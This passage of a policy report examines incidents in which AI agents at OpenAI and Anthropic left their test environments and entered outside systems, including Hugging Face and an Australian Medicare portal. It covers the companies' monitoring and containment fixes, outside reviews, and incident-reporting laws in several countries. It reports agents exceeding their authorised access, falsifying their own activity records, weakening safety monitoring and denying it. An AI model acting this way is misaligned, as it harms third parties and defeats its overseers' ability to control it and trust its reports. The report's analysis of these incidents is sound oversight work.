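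OpenAI had not finished some of this work when it published the plan. The "Changes made" section includes tools OpenAI "is developing", such as one for halting all evaluations of a particular type. But the company had paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's Michael Dalton said at a security conference in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*.

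### Anthropic's changes to testing

Anthropic had a similar blind spot. In April it began a company-wide security effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. For those, it relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly.

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. Before restarting its internal tests, it built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs and ends the task without waiting for a person to respond to its alert.

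Anthropic also asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Testers should keep tests off the internet by default, confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and check that the task can be solved. They should word limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). A false statement of fact can lead a model to treat real systems as simulated, as appears to have happened in Anthropic's break-ins.

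Testers sometimes give models internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, which at the time allowed internet access in all its cyber tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute has since changed this practice.

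In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A complete cut-off is cruder than a classifier, but it would have stopped the false police tip. A check for unexpected internet access would not have helped, because Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be online in that test. However, tests on imitation websites may show less about how a model behaves on real ones. The suspension also doesn't cover ordinary work inside the company, where some of the unintended actions Anthropic reported took place. Anthropic has promised better monitoring and more frequent reports on its models' behaviour, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

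| Measure | Status | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of tool-using training and evaluations | Required since August, with coverage still expanding | Little, because outside testers examined only the earlier system |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | In use for the most severe alerts | Nothing, unless OpenAI publishes how staff handled them |
| OpenAI's automatic shutdown | Promised | Nothing yet |
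| Anthropic's blocking classifier | In use for internal cyber evaluations and, in a modified form, some training | Its performance, if Anthropic gives a reviewer access |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers | In use, with similar rules promised for partners using Mythos 5 | Testers can confirm what they agreed to |
| Anthropic's suspension of live internet access | Done in October | Website owners might notice a failure |
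| Both companies' incident reports | Under way | Victims can compare them with their own logs |

### How much can outside reviewers verify?

Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that three weeks of testing inside OpenAI revealed new weaknesses in the monitoring the company used up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI has told METR that it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

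METR has also reviewed Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers posed by the company's own models. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capability, not the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Many smaller break-ins could still occur even when the risk of catastrophe is low.

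They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, though it did neither. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It saw extensive non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. But that review covers AI systems automating AI research, so it can't establish how well agents are monitored.

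Anthropic has missed problems in its own safeguards for long periods. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier for chemical and biological risks. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists problems from the same document, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. SE Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

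The point about authority is the most serious, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But even a reviewer without legal powers can help a company find problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered its January break-in while gathering records for METR in August. Anthropic then had Claude review the 9.2 million records flagged by its wider automated search. Outside reviewers couldn't read that many themselves, so they too would have to rely on AI models for much of the work.

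### When a registry's safeguard fails

A package registry can protect all its users at once, but a mistake in its own security also affects many projects. npm's Trusted Publishing defends against attacks that use stolen publishing tokens, like those on Nx and Cline. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish a package, and that repository's build pipeline then proves its identity for each release. The project no longer needs a long-lived token that someone could steal.

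*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a defect that the security firm Bloom Security found in Trusted Publishing. npm identified a repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. Names can change hands, so someone who acquired a trusted name could have passed as the original project without stealing any credentials.

The defect exposed more than 1,500 packages with over 10 million total downloads. These figures don't show that anyone attacked the packages. Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of them, but an exposed package is not necessarily malicious.

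GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the defect. According to Bloom, agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on some developers' machines. Agents would therefore have installed roughly 270 packages on a typical machine between the report and the fix, although few of those were probably exposed. Maintainers who had adopted the safeguard as intended had to wait for GitHub to repair it.

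### Limits that good intentions don't remove

In July, Hugging Face could see an intrusion but couldn't tell who was behind it. OpenAI had records of its agents' reasoning but wasn't looking for a break-in at another company. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

Sharing more logs would help, but an agent's logs can contain customers' private messages and passwords. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an unsolved problem.

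A developer can't monitor or ban people who run a downloaded open-weight model on their own machines. ThreatDown, which sells security software, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them as "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days, according to SecureWorld. The number of users may be far lower, because automated systems can download the same model repeatedly. Restricting open models would hurt defenders, since Hugging Face relied on one to investigate the July attack.

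Stolen and resold accounts do pass through the developer's systems, but under someone else's name, and bans do little to stop the resellers.

Victims often have no contract with the developer whose model harmed them. Hugging Face had OpenAI as a customer, but the people whose accounts OpenAI's agents entered on other services had no part in the test. A contract could have specified how quickly OpenAI had to notify them, which records it had to keep and who would pay for the clean-up. Without one, victims depend on the law or the developer's goodwill.

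Disclosure can also hurt the company that discloses. After OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) described AI companies, governments and safety researchers as completely unprepared. Such criticism is legitimate, but a competitor that never searches its records has nothing to disclose and may look safer than a company that searches and reports what it finds. Caution can also slow a company down, and OpenAI says that its security work significantly delayed its research.

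### The firms' case for voluntary action

The companies can point to results from acting voluntarily. OpenAI has published and continued to update a log of harm its models have caused to outsiders, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It also told JFrog, which makes its package store software, about a flaw the agents had exploited, so that JFrog could protect other customers. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together on the investigation.

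Voluntary disclosure can also lead other companies to find their own problems. OpenAI's report prompted Anthropic to search its records, and that search uncovered the break-ins by Claude. Anthropic later used details OpenAI had shared to build simulations for testing its own models. This happened without the need for a contract between the two companies, but it depended on OpenAI publishing enough detail and Anthropic choosing to look.

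Both companies have slowed some of their work, but Axios notes that neither is stopping. Anthropic argues that a single company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that preventing an industry-wide race requires coordination with governments. It wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way for all developers to slow down together as soon as possible.

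## What do national and regional laws require?

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. California has required some AI companies to report serious incidents since 1 January 2026, but a state official told lawmakers in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Other laws might have required a report. Some apply only to companies that train the largest AI models, and only to very serious harm, while others cover software products or important services, with or without AI, and apply to much smaller incidents.

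The table lists the main binding duties to report incidents.

| Law | In force | Who must report | To whom | First deadline | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
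| EU NIS2 Directive | National laws due by October 2024 | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | National authority or incident response team | 24 hours | €10 million or 2% of turnover, or more if a country chooses |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | 2 August 2025 | Providers of those models | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
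| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
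| UK NIS Regulations | May 2018 | Essential services and larger cloud providers | Sector regulator, or the Information Commissioner for cloud providers | 72 hours | £17 million |
| China's incident reporting measures | 1 November 2025 | Network operators in China | Usually the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Set by other laws |

### EU rules for software products

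The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and connected hardware that a company supplies commercially on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This includes coding agents that people install on their own machines. The maker of such an agent must report any actively exploited vulnerability, which is a flaw that a malicious actor has used in somebody's system without the owner's permission. It must also report any severe incident affecting the product's security, including anything that has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

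The maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. The maker must also inform affected users. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the maker files each report only once, and the response team that receives it shares it with its counterparts wherever the product is available.

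The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and prompt injection plausibly fits this definition. If criminals were using planted text to take over a coding agent, its maker would probably have to report this, even if it had no complete fix.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms that the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. But under the Act's timetable, the article on fines applies only from 11 December 2027, so there appears to be no EU fine for failing to report during the first 15 months.

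Most of the other duties begin on that date too. Makers will have to assess their products' security risks, meet basic security requirements, check the outside components they use and keep a software bill of materials. They will usually have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. Products already on the market will have to meet the new requirements only if the maker substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty covers them either way.

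The Act has a large gap for agents that run on their makers' servers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of non-binding guidance that the Commission adopted in July, explains that software people only use remotely normally falls outside the Act. If an installed app depends on a remote service from the same maker, the Act covers both. An AI chat agent that customers use through a browser is therefore probably exempt, but the Act would cover a desktop version of the same agent and the servers behind it.

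#### Open-source projects

Volunteers who publish free software have no duties as manufacturers. Companies and foundations that give long-term support to such software, where others will use it commercially, are "open-source software stewards" and have lighter duties. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop, and severe incidents affecting the development systems it provides. The Act exempts stewards from fines. The article that creates their duties also appears to apply only from December 2027.

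Many agent projects fall between a volunteer's hobby and a commercial product. Orrick reports that a company offering free and paid versions of the same program is treated as a steward for the free one. LiteLLM seems to fit this description, since it has a public release, which the October attack hit, and a private enterprise release, whose customers the attack did not affect. However, free software can count as commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other services. A regulator might take that view of Microsoft's agent-framework, which developers can use with the company's paid cloud.

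Both attacks came after 11 September, so anyone classified as a manufacturer would have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, while a steward probably did not have to report anything to them yet.

Package registries are mostly outside the Act, because hosting software for others does not in itself count as supplying it. Instead, the Act requires commercial manufacturers to check the free components they build into their products. This puts the duty on companies with money and customers, but they check a poisoned package only after the registry has distributed it.

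### EU rules for services and the largest models

NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations in sectors such as energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. EU countries had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024, and many were late. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble confirms that NIS2 covers cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet, if the provider is at least medium-sized. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and turnover of no more than €10 million are mostly exempt.

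Covered organisations have to control access to their systems, manage risks from their suppliers, and report incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage to other people. A company like Salesloft, which held tokens for hundreds of customers' accounts, would probably be covered if it offered its service in the EU, but a five-person start-up with as many tokens probably would not. The Commission proposed targeted amendments on 20 January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*.

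The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against attack, and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

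The protection duty is mainly meant to keep outsiders from stealing or tampering with a model, and does little for a company whose systems the model breaks into. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed is more specific and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

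Most of the AI Act's other requirements concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal kept the duty to report serious incidents involving the largest models. An agent that edits code or pays invoices would usually not count as high-risk, so the delay would make little difference to most of the kinds of incidents seen so far.

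### Three American states

The Californian, New York and Illinois laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to frontier developers, which the Californian law defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that builds agents on another company's model is therefore not covered, even if it has many customers.

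Frontier developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" results in harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

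A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight". Lawmakers therefore anticipated attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but made reporting depend on how much harm an attack causes.

Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In New York and Illinois, they will have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's legislators insisted on this earlier trigger after the governor proposed rules closer to California's. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of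 death or serious injury. The start date is 1 January 2027 in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and in Illinois, according to the government technology supplier Carahsoft.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the Cyber Resilience Act's maximum would be €250 million. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general enforces these laws, and victims cannot sue under them.

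Large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it, including its provisions on models used inside the company. A developer could therefore break the law by ignoring its own framework, even if it had no reportable incident. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit starting in 2028, the first such requirement in the country, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

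California and New York exempt the reports from public records laws and plan to publish only yearly summaries that leave out the companies' names. A company in Hugging Face's position could not rely on these summaries to find out who had attacked it.

### American federal policy

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Later that month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July. An October analysis on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

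Even a thorough check before release might have missed the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents involved ran on a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

NIST's standards work, including its draft paper on agent identity, is voluntary too, but it could affect the law indirectly. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules or guidance at least as strict as its own. California and New York can do the same for incident reporting.

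### The UK, China and Singapore

The UK has no law specifically for advanced AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. The NIS Regulations apply to operators of essential services and to cloud providers that are not small businesses. A cloud provider must report an incident that has a "substantial impact" on its service, so it may not have to report a data theft that leaves the service running. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend the rules to data centres and to firms that manage other companies' IT, and would shorten the first reporting deadline to 24 hours.

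China requires the fastest reporting of any country in the table. Network operators must report incidents that officials class as at least "relatively major", such as those that expose more than a million people's personal data or cause direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). These rules apply whether or not AI is involved. China has also issued warnings about particular agents. In February 2026, a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published a warning that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could expose users to attacks and data leaks, but the warning did not ban the software.

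Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what each agent can access, decide who is responsible for it, and require human approval at important points. It closely resembles the six agencies' guidance and is likewise not binding, though a company that ignored it might have more trouble defending its conduct in a dispute.

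### Three test cases

These laws are easiest to compare by applying them to the same events. The three cases here take place when every law in the first table is in force. In the first, a thief steals tokens from an AI vendor and uses them to get into its customers' accounts in several countries. In the second, attackers poison an agent package that people download worldwide. In the third, a frontier developer's agent enters another company's system during a test and injures no one.

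| Law | Stolen token | Poisoned package | Break-in during a test | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Clearly applies to a medium-sized or large cloud vendor | Arguably, to covered organisations that installed it | Arguably, to the victim | "considerable material or non-material damage" |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Arguably, if installed software depends on the vendor's service | Clearly applies to a commercial product, arguably to a free one | Arguably, to the maker of software that the agent exploited | "introduction or execution of malicious code"; "malicious actor" |
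| EU AI Act, largest models | Does not apply | Does not apply | Arguably, to the developer | "serious harm to property" |
| California, New York and Illinois | Do not apply | Do not apply | Do not apply on California's reading, but one clause is arguable | "death or bodily injury" |
| UK NIS Regulations | Arguably, to a larger cloud vendor | Arguably, to covered organisations that installed it | Arguably, to the victim | "substantial impact" |
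| China's measures | Arguably, to operators in China | Arguably, to operators in China | Arguably, if the victim is in China | "relatively major" |
| Singapore's framework, US federal framework, NIST standards | No binding duty | No binding duty | No binding duty | "voluntary" |

The stolen token is the easiest case for a cybersecurity law to cover, because NIS2's requirements depend on the service and the damage, not on whether the thief used an agent or the vendor's product contains a model. The American state laws do not apply, since the vendor is not a frontier developer. The harm would probably also be too small. If 700 organisations lost data, as may have happened with Drift, their average loss would need to exceed $1.4 million for the total to pass $1 billion. Data protection laws may also require notice if the thief takes personal data.

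What the law requires after a software package is poisoned depends mostly on who published it. The Cyber Resilience Act's description of a severe incident closely fits this kind of event, but the act applies in full only to software supplied commercially. A commercial publisher could therefore face a 24-hour reporting deadline, while a volunteer whose package spread the same malware to as many users would face none.

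#### The break-in during a test

The third case is the hardest, and officials have already had to decide a version of it. Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, so three of the four definitions clearly do not fit.

The fourth, on deception, is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes safety evaluations, but the law's text has that exclusion only in the clause on deception. It covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym tested hacking. The outside investigators later found that some agents had learned to falsify parts of their own activity records, which could count as deceiving OpenAI's monitoring. Snow spoke on 10 August,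 before that finding became public.

Even so, a prosecutor would have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the investigators found only small trials of the behaviour. California's reading is therefore reasonable, but others are possible. The two cases OpenAI described in October, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring and one denied doing so, seem to fit the clause better. New York and Illinois use largely the same definitions as California, so a similar attack in 2027 would probably have the same legal outcome in all three states.

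The AI Act could apply if a regulator treated the break-in as serious harm to property. But the Act largely excludes research and testing on models before release, so OpenAI could argue that its prototype was exempt. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a software maker to report a flaw in its product if a "malicious actor" has exploited it. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's package store software, but only to pass a test. Lawmakers presumably had criminals and hostile states in mind, and it is unclear whether "malicious actor" covers such an agent. The flaw is equally dangerous to other users of the software whether or not the agent counts as malicious.

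Under NIS2, any duty to report would fall on the company whose systems the agent entered, which would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The agent's developer might not have to report to anyone, even though it may be the only one able to identify the intruder.

### Why the laws miss so much

The AI laws focus on the company that trained the model and the worst harms the model could cause. This approach suits the danger lawmakers had in mind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but does not suit agents, because even a modest model can do serious damage with an access token that has broad permissions. None of the three state laws would cover the PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent destroyed a live database but caused nothing close to a catastrophe.

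The cybersecurity laws cover more incidents because they include harm that "could" happen and apply regardless of how the attacker worked. But coverage also depends on company size and commercial status. This can leave out small vendors and volunteer projects, which often hold credentials or publishing rights that reach thousands of others. The danger depends more on the reach of an organisation's agents than on its size.

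Few of the laws cover in any detail how agents should get their credentials. NIS2 requires access controls in general terms, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require products to protect against unauthorised access. Neither limits how broad an agent's token may be or how long it may last. Reporting duties apply after an incident, so they would have helped LiteLLM's users much less than cancelling one leaked key would have.

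### Narrow or wider duties?

Supporters of narrow reporting duties argue that broad ones burden both companies and the officials who read the reports. California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The state's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 deliberately does not cover every security incident at an AI company. An agency with a few specialists could easily miss a serious warning among thousands of reports about blocked login attempts. Detailed reports on unfixed flaws can also help attackers, so the Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities delay sharing some of them.

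Narrow laws are easier to pass. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. A year later its author, state senator Scott Wiener, proposed the narrower SB 53, which became law. Wiener told KQED in July that the law was still strong.

The argument for wider duties is that rules triggered only by a catastrophe give little warning before one happens. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI, which opposed that bill, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. An early version of New York's law was also broader, covering events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" even if nobody had yet been hurt, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

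Voluntary disclosure also leaves outsiders unable to compare companies. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that other developers may have had failures without reporting them. Meta has since disclosed incidents too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack.

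The argument that reporting is too burdensome is much weaker against a rule requiring frontier developers to report whenever their agents enter an outside system without permission than against a duty covering every company and every fault. Judging by what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed so far, the narrower rule might produce a few dozen reports a year from those two companies. It could protect those who report in the same way as the Cyber Resilience Act, under which filing a notification does not by itself increase a company's liability. The narrower rule would not cover small vendors or open-source projects, for which a broad reporting duty could be too heavy.

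A shorter reporting deadline would have had limited effect in July, because OpenAI published its disclosure on 21 July, a day after it found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files. That would have met even a 72-hour rule. Most of the delay came earlier, while OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. New York's law could help a little, because its clock starts when a company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But a company that has not connected its own warnings can honestly say it had no such belief, so a reporting law works best alongside a duty to monitor.

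## Who must be told when an agent crosses a border?

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government server. OpenAI knew by mid-August but told nobody in Australia until September, and no Australian law appears to have set it a deadline. Australia's reporting duties fall mainly on organisations that suffer a breach, such as operators of critical infrastructure and companies that lose personal data. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had not noticed the breach and so could not report it.

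### The Medicare portal

Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI had asked this agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It had no instructions to hack anything, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later. The model was an internal experiment that ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products. When it had trouble finding the figure, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where researchers normally look up totals, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account.

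Most of the dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time and come from documents tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Many reports date the entry a day earlier, to 18 June, because it was still 18 June in California.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
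| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the entry while reviewing old training and test runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia takes security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff see the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
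| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach | 97 |

Apparently nobody knew for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before sending the email, and the government took another 14 days to tell the public. The company was responsible for about two thirds of the delay after the discovery.

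OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He said OpenAI had learned that it is better to share partial information early. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

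OpenAI's email was not fully accurate, even after a month of investigation. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, but that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. In its public statement later that month, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had retrieved credentials, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. It still reported no access to individual patients' records. An agency that relied on the email would have had no reason to replace the credentials.

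The government needed some of its 14 days to check that the flaw was real and begin fixing it, and an earlier announcement could have drawn attackers to the server. But the email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. After confirming the flaw, Services Australia took a week to ask OpenAI for details, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

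The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had tested its procedures against malicious attacks but had not designed them to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether this incident was of a new kind, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

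OpenAI's review also identified activity at other Australian agencies that is harder to classify. Its agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system of Victoria's health department, retrieving settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible. In New South Wales, an agent looking for crime statistics received configuration details and logs from a public crime-mapping tool. Lawmakers who required companies to report every unauthorised entry would have to decide whether such cases count.

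### What Australia has decided so far

On 10 November, the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It initially withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) gives the wording of the main proposals. Under several of them, officials need only "consider" or "explore" a measure, so the government has committed to studying those measures but not yet to adopting them.

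| Measure | Where it comes from | What the government has agreed to | Law in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents | Recommendation 3, "consider" | Accepted, and ministers plan mandatory protections in a bill | No |
| Legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses | Recommendation 4, "explore options" | Accepted | No |
| A "failure to prevent" offence, or criminal penalties for serious breaches of regulation | Recommendation 8, "consider options" | Accepted, without a draft offence | No |
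| An AI safety regulator with power to seek large penalties | Announcement by Albanese | Promised | No |

The Australian government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. It is considering six duties for AI companies, including notifying it rapidly of incidents, keeping models secure throughout development and allowing independent evaluation. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Until parliament passes a law, a company in OpenAI's position has no new duty. The recommendations set no start date for any new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

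Critics who think this response exceeds the harm can quote the government, since Albanese called the incident's direct implications "minor". The portal also held mostly non-sensitive statistics. Checking the inbox more than once a day and repairing the server would have dealt with much of the problem, without a regulator or a new crime. Criminal penalties could also backfire by giving companies a reason to search less thoroughly for breaches that might get them prosecuted. OpenAI found this breach by searching its own records, which it said was costing more than $500,000 a day.

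Others think the response is too weak. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants Australia to prosecute OpenAI and hold its officers accountable. Mehreen Faruqi, a Greens senator, called for a halt to new data centres until regulation is in place.

The harm was low largely because of what this server held, so it is a poor guide to the right response. An agent that could run commands on a server with patient records might have read them. The case for mandatory reporting looks strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome it. The case for a new crime is less certain, and the protections in recommendation 4 would need to be in place first for companies to keep searching their records.

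### Can anyone be guilty if nobody ordered the break-in?

OpenAI admits in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". A prosecutor would still have to prove what someone intended or knew.

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access restricted data without authority, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Applied to the Medicare portal, the offence has three main parts:

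1. A person caused access to the data and meant to do so.
2. An access control system, such as a login, restricted access to that data.
3. The person knew that the access was unauthorised.

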